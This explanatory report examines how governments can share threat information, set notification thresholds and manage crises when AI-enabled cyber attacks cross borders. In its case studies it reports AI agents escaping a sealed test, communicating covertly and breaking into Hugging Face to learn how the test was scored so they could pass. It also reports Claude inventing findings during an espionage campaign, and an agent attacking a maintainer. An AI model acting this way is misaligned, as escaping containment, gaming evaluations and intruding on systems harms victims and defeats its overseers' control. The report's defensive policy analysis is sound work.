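# How governments can share information and manage crises when AI-enabled cyber attacks cross borders

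## AI-enabled attacks that cross borders, and why governments need to talk during them

An AI-enabled cyber attack is one in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work of breaking into or disrupting computer systems, whether or not a person directs it. In 2026 such attacks became routine for the agencies that protect government networks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian federal networks, reported that by November attackers had used AI agents (programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own) in "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reported that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts at about the same time.

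The attacker, the machines that carry the attack and the victims are often in different countries. Technical teams may then fail to contain the attack because each has only part of the evidence, and political leaders may mistake an accident or a criminal attack for a hostile act by another state. Governments have some arrangements to reduce both risks, from routine exchanges between technicians to hotlines between capitals. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

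### Why no government sees the whole attack

Attackers rarely connect directly to a target. NCSC-UK's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners, describes how they usually route their traffic instead. They hijack many devices, mostly home and small-office routers, and send traffic through a chain of them. The last device is usually in the same region as the target. A company in Madrid that checks its records may therefore see only what looks like a visit from a Spanish household. The Spanish authorities can examine that router and find the next link, perhaps in Japan, but their powers don't extend to devices there.

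A Chinese company ran one such network, which infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024. Even mapping a whole network does not necessarily identify the attacker, because several groups may share it and some networks also have legitimate customers.

The timing of an inquiry matters when attackers use rented cloud machines. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a warning of 5 December about largely automated campaigns against organisations around the world, lists internet addresses from which attackers had worked. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI.) The FBI cautioned that a cloud provider may since have given the same address to a harmless customer. A foreign investigator who asks a week late could block or blame the wrong customer.

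Companies hold much of the remaining evidence. The victim can see the damage, the cloud provider can see some of the traffic, and the developer of an AI model can see the instructions that someone gave it. In many countries, an incident response team (CSIRT or CERT) assembles this evidence. These technical teams, often national, receive reports of cyber incidents, help contain them, and pass on news from abroad. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's team dated 21 July, relayed what a foreign company had disclosed about a break-in. The companies involved held the logs that could explain the break-in.

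Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible for it. Technical evidence is not enough to establish this, because it leads to a machine, and governments need to know who gave the orders. When an attack uses AI, it is also possible that nobody ordered it.

### Who is acting: people with AI help, AI under direction, and AI alone

The simplest case is a human attacker who uses AI as an assistant. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the attack to one person or a small group with low to medium skill, probably seeking money and with no known link to a state. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write tools, and moved on from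 networks that were well defended. But the report also notes that such a large and varied set of tools would normally indicate a well-resourced team. An official in one of the affected countries could easily have suspected a state for the same reason.

AI did far more of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group behind it GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

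The company estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people did the rest. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure effort and understate people's role in directing the intrusions, which matters for attribution. People picked the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided what to steal.

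This evidence is limited because Anthropic could see only the use of its own model and, although it described the operation at length, did not publish its grounds for attributing the operation to China. During the operation, Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, with no human attacker behind them. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack in an environment it intended to seal off from the internet, but the agents got out. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 to 13 July, and found that the agents had run their own commands on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) stressed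 that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking anyone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents did it. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning with a researcher from Redwood Research. The paper estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get a passing mark on tasks, many of which were impossible. The numbers are approximate because the records were incomplete and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The finding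 about motive is still better founded than most judgements about an attacker's intent, since investigators can rarely read what an attacker was thinking.

### What AI changes for diplomacy

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement that AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. They wrote that the timeline for the coming change "is not years, it is months." Their advice, mainly for company leaders, covers patching, access controls and rehearsing for a breach. They praised the exchange of threat information among the five allies but did not say how any of them would reach a government outside the alliance during an attack.

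Speed is the easiest change to document. Two days after the joint statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said that defenders in some cases now have hours to respond, where they used to have days or weeks. At Hugging Face, the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. The FBI now recommends that organisations set their systems to cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and that staff review the action afterwards. If that advice is right, calls between governments will come too late for the first steps of containment. Governments can still affect the following hours and days, when victims elsewhere need a warning and ministers need an explanation of the attack. A foreign ministry that spends the first night finding out whom to call will lose much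 of that time.

AI also lets attackers hit more targets at once. An attack on one ministry concerns two or three governments at most, whereas the firewall campaign gave dozens a reason to open an inquiry, each with a small sample of the evidence. The evidence becomes harder to interpret, too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took some 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and the company wrote that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Attacks therefore get faster while sorting the evidence, on which attribution depends, takes longer, unless defenders also use AI. Hugging Face did, and said it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

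AI also makes the intent behind an attack harder to judge. Euronews' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI-powered cyberattacks. Here’s why* (2026) reports that, according to Australia's cyber security agency, AI is helping both criminals and state-backed hackers. When both use the same publicly available tools, it is hard to tell from the tools who is using them. The scale of an operation was once a fair hint that a state was involved, but one person with a subscription, or a laboratory that has lost track of a test, can now reach that scale.

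According to CISA's alert, the new AI frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but attackers still use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses. Ordinary defences therefore still help, as the firewall campaign's failures against better-protected networks also suggest. This is reassuring for technicians, but it helps diplomats less, because they need to establish what an attacker intended, and familiar techniques do not show that.

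### Failed containment and misread intent

In 2017 a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 systems around the world. Containment failed on this scale even though the attack needed no AI. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recalls in its comment *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) that the damage continued until a young researcher found a kill switch. It concludes from this attack and a second outbreak weeks later that countries need technical authority, trusted information and backchannels, both with one another and with companies. It also observes that such crises have improved resilience and that fewer people now see a global cyber catastrophe as inevitable.

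The Hugging Face case shows more clearly how much shared evidence can help, although the exchange there was between two companies. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd activity on its own systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Within a day of comparing evidence, the companies established that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier. If the two halves of the evidence had been in countries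 whose technical teams had no working contact, the comparison might have taken much longer or never have happened.

The same week shows how an honest observer could misread intent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a campaign by an autonomous agent system and referred throughout to an attacker, though the company did not know which model was involved. It said that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, also described the agents as the attacker's. This was the natural reading, because hundreds of agents had worked together for days, stolen credentials and hidden files with outside services, which looked like planning by someone with a purpose. If the company had been a defence ministry and the laboratory had been in a rival country, the same reading would have been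 an accusation against a state. AI agents can reach government systems too, as an OpenAI agent did when it breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026.

A government can also see an attack where there is none. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's platforms and the systems of several American agencies, including the National Security Agency. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials blamed technical faults for most of the disruption, but the Department of Agriculture did report a cyber security incident in its systems. People inside the government had to tell real attacks from technical faults, and the FBI did not name a group or state behind the AI-driven campaigns it warned about in December.

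Such an error could lead to escalation, the worsening of a conflict between states, through a public accusation, a retaliatory intrusion, or worse. This is an inference, since none of the attacks described here set off a military confrontation. Leaders who suspect a rival also usually have other evidence and time to examine it. Governments still have reason to prepare, because AI shortens that time and adds attacks that nobody ordered, in which a government's first guess about its rival is likely to be wrong.

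### Sharing information, notifying and managing a crisis

Governments can talk to each other about cyber attacks in ways that differ in purpose and in who does the talking.

Information sharing is the routine exchange of technical facts about threats, whether or not there is an emergency. The British advisory on hijacked routers is an example. According to NCSC-NZ's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), New Zealand's notice of the same advisory, 15 international partners from nine other countries backed it. Beyond those partners, NCC-CSIRT (2026), the incident response team of Nigeria's communications regulator, drew on the advisory for its own warning. Technicians can share these facts without asking a minister, and nobody has to admit to being under attack.

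A notification is a message telling another government that a particular incident has happened or is under way. Suppose someone is attacking German hospitals through servers rented from a Brazilian company. The German authorities could send a notification telling their Brazilian counterparts when the attack began and which servers it uses, and asking them to preserve the records. A notification is riskier for the sender than an advisory, because it reveals that the sender has a problem and how much it can see. The sender may also have to notify a government it half suspects.

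Crisis management covers the joint decisions and actions that contain an incident and keep it from becoming a conflict. In the same example, it would begin once Germany and Brazil agreed which servers to shut down and when, and promised not to name a culprit until both had examined the records. Officials with political authority have to take part, because a technical team can isolate a server but cannot promise that its government will hold off on retaliating. When two governments barely speak, a third may have to carry messages between them. Chatham House proposes Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as possible hosts for such backchannels, which it considers essential if US-China talks on AI stall.

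## Which incidents should be reported to another government

An incident is notifiable if it meets the threshold, the stated condition under which one government must notify another. In the example of the German hospitals and the Brazilian servers, the two governments would need to agree in advance whether an attack on hospitals counts, how much damage it must do, and how sure Germany must be that the servers are in Brazil. Otherwise an official on duty has to decide, at night and with incomplete logs, whether to tell a foreign government about a weakness at home, and will often think it safer to wait until morning.

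The threshold also determines how many messages a channel carries. If governments report only incidents with mass casualties, the channel may go unused for years, and the people at each end will get no practice in using it. Reporting every intrusion would produce so many messages that duty officers would soon stop reading them closely. If 55 of the governments affected by the firewall campaign of early 2026 had each notified the other 54, that one campaign would have produced 2,970 notifications. A vague threshold also causes trouble, because each government can interpret it to include the incidents it wants to hear about and exclude those it would rather keep quiet.

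A reporting definition can miss an obvious case, as happened in California in 2026. SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The problem extends beyond California because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among what California still has to secure. SB 53 covers what companies tell a state, but governments also have to define which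 incidents they will report to each other.

### Four ways to set a threshold

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews long-standing reporting rules in public health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields as possible models. Those rules base reporting on a list of events, measured harm, the risk to other countries, or near misses.

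The simplest way to decide which incidents to report is to list them. Under the International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO), in force since 2007, a government must report even a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other outbreaks, a national office asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if the cause is unconfirmed.

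Officials can apply a list quickly and with little argument. A list for cyber incidents might include AI agents operating outside their developer's control, or any intrusion into a nuclear command network. But a list covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. Smallpox was easy to list because doctors had known it for centuries, but the AI attacks of 2026 would have been hard to list in 2023. The health regulations address this problem with the four questions, which can apply to a disease that nobody has named yet.

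If a reporting threshold is based on measured harm, two governments can check an incident against the same figures. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, classifies an incident as major if it affects a critical service and passes set limits. These include more than 10 percent of clients or more than 100,000 of them affected, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a cost above €100,000. SB 53 uses much higher figures, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

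Neither cost threshold would suit a channel between governments. Many ordinary ransomware attacks cost more than €100,000, so the lower threshold would include too many incidents. A billion-dollar threshold would exclude nearly all incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. Cost is also among the last things anyone learns about an attack, while officials can often tell on the first day how long it has lasted and how many countries it has affected.

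SB 53 sets lower thresholds for some incidents. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, must be reported if it causes any death or injury. An incident that causes neither must be reported only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and thereby materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, which largely explains why the law did not cover that incident. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state may then pass the report to its legislature, governor and agencies or to the federal government, but the law does not list any foreign government as a recipient.

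Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or infringements of fundamental rights. A provider has 48 hours to report a disruption of infrastructure and longer for most other incidents. Gomez and colleagues object that nobody can test for an infringement of fundamental rights under time pressure, and recommend agreeing on measurable stand-ins beforehand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including this one, to December 2027 and August 2028.

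Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any accident whose radiation could cross a border, however slight the damage at home. Governments adopted the convention within five months of the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had not warned its neighbours, and admitted the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had picked up the fallout. The seven-level scale of nuclear accidents, introduced in 1990, is used to inform the public and does not affect the duty to notify.

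Reporting any incident that could endanger another country is the most natural rule for neighbours, because it makes a government consider the danger to others before the damage at home. Applied literally to cyber attacks, though, the rule would cover almost every incident, since the same routers and software are used everywhere. It needs a further condition, for instance that the other government could act on the warning, such as by shutting down a server, protecting a particular network or calling off a planned response. The EU's network for managing cyber crises, EU-CyCLONe, has a narrower trigger of this sort and becomes active when an incident exceeds one member state's capacity or has a significant impact on two or more.

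Near misses are events in which serious harm almost happened. In civil aviation, international rules bar accident investigators from apportioning blame, which Gomez and colleagues regard as essential to getting people to report. The EU's directive on plants that handle dangerous substances also covers near misses, but no binding law on AI requires anyone to report them separately. The no-blame principle is hard to reproduce between rival governments, because a near miss reveals a weakness that the other side could exploit. Experts working with the OECD also could not reliably tell near misses from other hazards. For both reasons, near misses are better suited to routine information sharing than to an urgent line.

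### Eight criteria in a fixed order

Gomez and colleagues combined these approaches into one procedure for AI incidents. From 27 candidates they chose eight criteria. An incident ends in referral to international handling, which the paper calls escalation, in an alert to other countries, or in no action. The assessor works through the criteria in this order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor records high, medium or low confidence. If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays in the process while someone looks for more.
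2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military and national security uses, but the paper proposes no exclusions.
3. Has an emergency occurred that calls for immediate referral? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or stop a system. Nobody has to show that harm has followed.
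4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with another incident in the past 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the kind of cause, the assessor adds up the harm.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, the assessor refers the incident.
6. Does the way it is spreading call for international coordination? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough for referral. So is harm that is spreading across a border, if stopping it requires action abroad or if the harm is irreversible. Other spread across a border leads to an alert.
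7. Has one country suffered permanent harm with consequences for others? This also leads to referral.
8. Was there a near miss that could have been severe, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? This leads to an alert.

The list omits the attacker's intent because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours and do not need it to decide whether other countries should know. The health regulations likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This is probably the procedure's most useful feature for rival governments, because one can notify the other before anyone has determined who was responsible.

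GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, was one of the paper's test cases. The paper reported high confidence that AI was a cause and treated the case as in scope. None of the three emergencies applied, since nobody sought help with a weapon or stole model weights, and Anthropic kept control of Claude and was able to disrupt the campaign. The paper identified no earlier incident with the same cause, so it assessed this one alone. It recorded harm to infrastructure and privacy, and rated the incident level 4 because the campaign had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries. That rating was enough for referral at the fifth criterion, so the remaining three were not needed.

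Assessors could dispute the rating because few intrusions were confirmed and the intruders wanted information rather than disruption. An assessor who chose level 3 would go on to the sixth criterion and still refer the incident, because harm was confirmed in two countries. If all the successful intrusions had been in one country, the decision would depend on whether the stolen information mattered to other countries, since stolen information can't be made secret again. Different assessors would therefore be fairly likely to refer the incident, but they could do so for different reasons and would then send different messages.

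### The test on ten incidents

The procedure was tested on ten real incidents, with variations. Five ended in referral: GTG-1002, the mass production of sexualised fake images with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, an influence campaign by Russian military intelligence, and an operation within that campaign to plant disinformation in AI training data. Two ended in an alert. One was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers reached about 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. The other was an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The remaining three were dropped: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, Israeli military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

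The paper reports that the criteria worked reliably for distinct, severe events in which someone can trace what the AI did, which is encouraging for their use in cyber attacks. The severity scale hardly worked for psychological harm, because it relies on tangible damage. In nearly every case the assessors lacked information, most often information that an AI developer held. Three of the four incidents in the Russian campaign had left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had to connect them. By then, the periods for treating incidents as a pattern could have run out, and the procedure has no way to reopen those periods. The sixth criterion also depends partly on whether the affected country can cope on its own, which nobody can judge in an emergency unless countries have assessed their capacity beforehand.

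This is weak evidence that the criteria pick the right incidents. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and scored them with hindsight, with no independent answer for comparison. The tenth case is a component of the ninth, and only GTG-1002 resembles the attacks that a cyber channel would handle. The scoring is also inconsistent. The paper proposes no exclusions, yet it drops the military targeting case as out of scope, and it gives conflicting accounts of whether the fake images reached the severe level. If one team applied the criteria inconsistently, officials from two rival governments are likely to disagree too. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently and proposes exercises with policymakers and developers. A harder test would be to give duty officers from two governments the same file separately and compare their decisions.

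The paper's criteria were published three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so they could not have been fitted to it. During the attack, OpenAI did not know that its agents had got out, so it could not have confirmed that it was able to stop them. Being unable to confirm this is one of the three emergencies that call for immediate referral, but nobody knew enough at the time to make that assessment. By the time OpenAI found out, the attack was over. An assessor might then have found that control was restored and the damage moderate, and sent an alert about a near miss. The same incident could lead to either response, depending on when it was assessed. A rule for governments should therefore specify whether a loss of control still counts after it has ended. It probably should count, because other governments may have unexplained traces of the same agents.

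### Hard cases

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards, and the developer won't see how it is used. A rule that requires a report only after harm has occurred therefore gives no warning. SB 53 requires a report only after a death or injury. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should report the incident to EU regulators within five days, and Gomez and colleagues want immediate referral.

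Telling a rival government about a stolen model may prompt it to seek a copy itself. The reporting government can reduce this risk by describing what the model can do and how to recognise its use, without saying how it was stolen. The threshold for reporting should also depend on how much more capable the stolen model is than models anyone can download. If it is no more capable, the theft mainly affects the developer.

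Another difficulty is that many small intrusions with a single cause can each seem too minor to report. The firewall campaign broke into an average of about 11 firewalls per country, too few for any national team to call a foreign government. SB 53 would miss such a campaign because it counts harm from single incidents. DORA requires firms to add up related incidents over six months and to check for them every month. The 30 days that Gomez and colleagues allow for incidents with a shared technical cause would also have been enough to cover the 38-day campaign, because each new intrusion would have restarted the count.

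Adding up the incidents is harder, because no single country saw the whole campaign. Technical teams would have to pool their counts through routine information sharing, and a notification would be due once the total passed the threshold. One message from whoever first saw the pattern could then replace thousands. Governments would have to agree on what counts as the same cause, but Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that even imperfect provisional groupings would give them something to use now and improve later.

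States spy on one another and do not expect their rivals to report their own spying. An agreement that required this would fail at once because each side would stay silent, and the breach could discredit the parts of the agreement that might have worked. The duty to report espionage can reasonably fall on a government that discovers an intrusion and learns that others are affected. In the SolarWinds campaign, intruders had access for about fourteen months and corrupted software updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations, so whoever discovered it had many organisations to warn. Under such a rule, the United States might have told the governments of GTG-1002's other victims, without expecting Beijing to announce the operation.

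A state can lose control of a cyber operation. NotPetya, a destructive malware outbreak in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage around the world. A state that has released something like this has reason to help stop it but will not want to admit responsibility. If the reporting threshold depends only on an incident's effects, the state can send a technical warning about the malware without saying who made it.

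The most ambiguous case involved no known attack. From 11 to 17 November 2026, outages hit JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Microsoft and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyber attack or of a link between the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and patches can themselves cause faults. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage.

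A reporting threshold based on users affected or hours lost could easily have covered that week's events, while one based on confirmed attacks would have excluded them. Under the eight criteria, the case would have remained undecided at the first criterion while investigators looked for evidence of AI's role. But other governments mainly needed to know that the US government did not think the country was under attack, and none of these rules would have required anyone to tell them.

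### Questions as well as warnings

If a channel is only for confirmed incidents, governments can't use it when suspicion is highest. During the November outages, an American official might have wanted to ask a rival government whether it knew anything about them, and the rival might have wanted to hear that the United States was not about to blame it. The health regulations allow questions about unconfirmed events. The WHO can ask a government to verify reports of an outbreak from other sources, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

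Governments have good reasons to be cautious about asking each other about an incident. A government that asks reveals what it has noticed and what it cannot explain, and a government could send questions just to learn what its rival can detect. An innocent government may take a question as an accusation. A denial proves little, although an official who gives a false one risks being caught and disbelieved next time.

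These risks justify a high threshold for questions, but not a ban. A government might ask only when an incident has serious effects, its cause is unknown, and the government is considering a public accusation or other action against the state it is asking. It would describe what it had observed, and the other state would have to acknowledge the message within a fixed time, even if it had no answer yet. Governments could also use the same line to reassure each other, for example by saying that a large outage looks like a technical fault. Such messages would be rare and take little effort, and they might prevent the most damaging kind of misreading.

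### Whether a report needs proof that AI was involved

A channel for AI incidents needs a boundary, and requiring proof of AI involvement would set a clear one. Without that requirement, officials could end up handling every serious cyber crime, since almost any attacker may have used a chatbot. Two rival governments may also agree to discuss AI only because the subject is narrow. Gomez and colleagues warn that referring incidents on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process.

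However, proof that an attack used AI tends to come late, and from someone other than the victim. A hospital can see commands arriving on its servers but may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote them. The model's developer could tell, but it may be abroad and unaware that its model is involved. Over a third of recent cases in the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, have no known developer. Requiring proof before an incident is reported would also reward attackers who hide their use of AI, and would give a reluctant government an excuse not to report. The government receiving the report needs to take much the same first steps whether or not AI was used, because attackers who use AI still exploit familiar weaknesses.

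Most existing rules call for a report without proof of what caused the incident. The health regulations cover events merely associated with a disease, and DORA applies regardless of who caused the incident. Under the EU's code of practice, a company should report a serious cyber security breach once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. SB 53 sets a stricter test, that a model "materially" contributed.

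Governments should notify each other when they have reason to suspect that an attack used AI, without waiting for confirmation. The sender should state its reason, such as a pace of work that no human team could keep up or a developer's report of misuse, and its level of confidence. If the suspicion proves wrong, the sender can correct it in a second message, and the recipient will still have received the attacker's server addresses in time to block them. If there is no sign of AI, the existing contact points for cyber incidents can handle the case.

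## What technical teams share with each other, and what they hold back

When one government warns another about an attack, the most useful part of the message is often a short technical list, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers. National incident response teams send each other lists like this every day, mostly outside emergencies. They also withhold a lot, sometimes for good reasons.

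### What the teams exchange

Technical teams most often share indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an attacker has been at work. An indicator may be a server's address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It is always the same for the same file, but changes completely if even one character in the file is altered. Indicators are easy for machines to use. For example, a firewall can load thousands of addresses and block them all.

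Teams also describe how attackers behave, for example that an intruder logs in with an administrator's stolen password and first deletes the backups. An analyst has to turn this description into a search that fits the local network. Other messages concern vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in software that let attackers in. A team may also ask for help with something only its foreign counterpart can do, such as persuading a local hosting company to preserve a server's records.

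Such exchanges depend on teams knowing who they are dealing with. FIRST, the global Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, has several hundred member teams from more than 100 countries, and existing members vouch for new ones. In the EU, the CSIRTs network links the national teams of all the member states. Some networks include teams from rival countries. China's national team belongs to FIRST and to APCERT, an Asia-Pacific group whose members include teams from Japan, Australia and Taiwan. Politics can still affect membership, as in 2019, when FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls. These networks are separate from the directories that diplomats keep.

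### One indicator, from Hamburg to Porto

Suppose the attack on German hospitals, carried out through servers rented from a Brazilian company, begins in Hamburg. At two in the morning, a hospital's security software flags an unfamiliar program that keeps contacting an address in Brazil. The hospital sends the address and the program's hash to the German national team. An analyst there removes anything that could identify patients and checks that no legitimate customer is using the same address.

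The team then writes the indicator in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for threat information. OASIS, an industry standards body, maintains the format and published a revision, *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01*, in April 2025. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to look for, here the address, and the time from which it is valid. The team can also add an expiry time, a confidence level and a link to a separate record describing the malicious program. Because the fields are standard, a computer in Portugal can read the indicator without anyone retyping it.

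TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the companion standard for moving such records between computers. The German team puts the indicator in a collection on its TAXII server. The Portuguese team's system checks that collection at set intervals, finds the new record and downloads it.

What the Portuguese team may do next depends on the record's label under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). *TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022) points out that organisations' own classification schemes are often incompatible. The protocol gives them a common set of labels. INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute, describes the protocol in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* as a scheme for information that is sensitive but unclassified.

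| Label | Who may receive the information | What the Portuguese team could do |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | Nothing outside the conversation |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation | Protect its own network |
| TLP:AMBER | The organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Send the address to Portuguese hospitals |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community | Also send it to security firms and other teams |
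| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get explicit permission from the source before sharing information more widely than its label allows. If the German team chose TLP:RED out of caution and then went home, hospitals in Porto would stay exposed until someone reached the team for permission. The labels rely mostly on trust. A team that ignores one may break no law, but others will probably share less with it in future.

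In this case the label is TLP:AMBER. The Portuguese team passes the address to hospitals, and one in Porto blocks it at its firewall. The hospital also searches its past records and finds that one of its machines contacted the address the day before. The Portuguese team can report this in a "sighting", which OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Examples* describes as a STIX record used to tell others that someone has seen a particular indicator. The German team now knows that the attack has reached a second country, which may meet the threshold for a notification.

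The automated steps take only seconds. Most of the delay comes from people, who have to notice the attack, check the evidence, choose a label and decide whether to block. Skipping those checks would save hours, but an attacker could then, for example, route an attack through a hospital's laboratory supplier and cause hospitals across Europe to cut themselves off from that supplier.

### What an AI-enabled attack adds to the record

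Technical teams can block a server using its network address and a file using its hash, but neither shows whether a person was directing the attack, which ministers will want to know. The evidence for that includes the AI model and version used, the accounts that used it, the instructions it received and the company that supplied the computing power. The most informative item may be the AI agent's log, which records its actions and often its reasoning. Anthropic could describe how people directed GTG-1002's intrusions because it had the records of their work with Claude.

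Current formats have no standard place for much of this. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* sets tests for exchanging about 20 kinds of information, including campaigns, malware, tools, infrastructure, vulnerabilities and sightings. None is named for an AI model, its instructions or an agent's log. Teams can improvise by entering the model as a tool, putting the rest in a note or defining their own extension. But if the German team enters a model as a tool and the Japanese team describes it in a note, neither can easily search the other's records for it.

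The missing fields matter more for explaining an attack than for tracing its source. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July break-in to OpenAI's agents with ordinary indicators that technicians could have exchanged ten years ago. Investigators needed the agents' messages and recorded reasoning to work out the motive.

Logs like these are hard to share because they are very large and may contain victims' passwords, stolen files and details of a network's weak points. A small agreed extension to STIX would therefore be more useful than a way to send whole logs. It could record the model and version, the computing provider, any evidence that a person approved a step, and the developer's reference number for the stored log. A foreign team could then ask for the few lines it needs.

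### Why indicators go stale

A block works only while the attacker keeps using what defenders have blocked. If an attacker uses a server for 24 hours and a warning takes six hours to reach a foreign firewall after the first detection, the firewall can stop the attack for the remaining 18. If the attacker changes servers every four hours, the same warning arrives too late to block anything.

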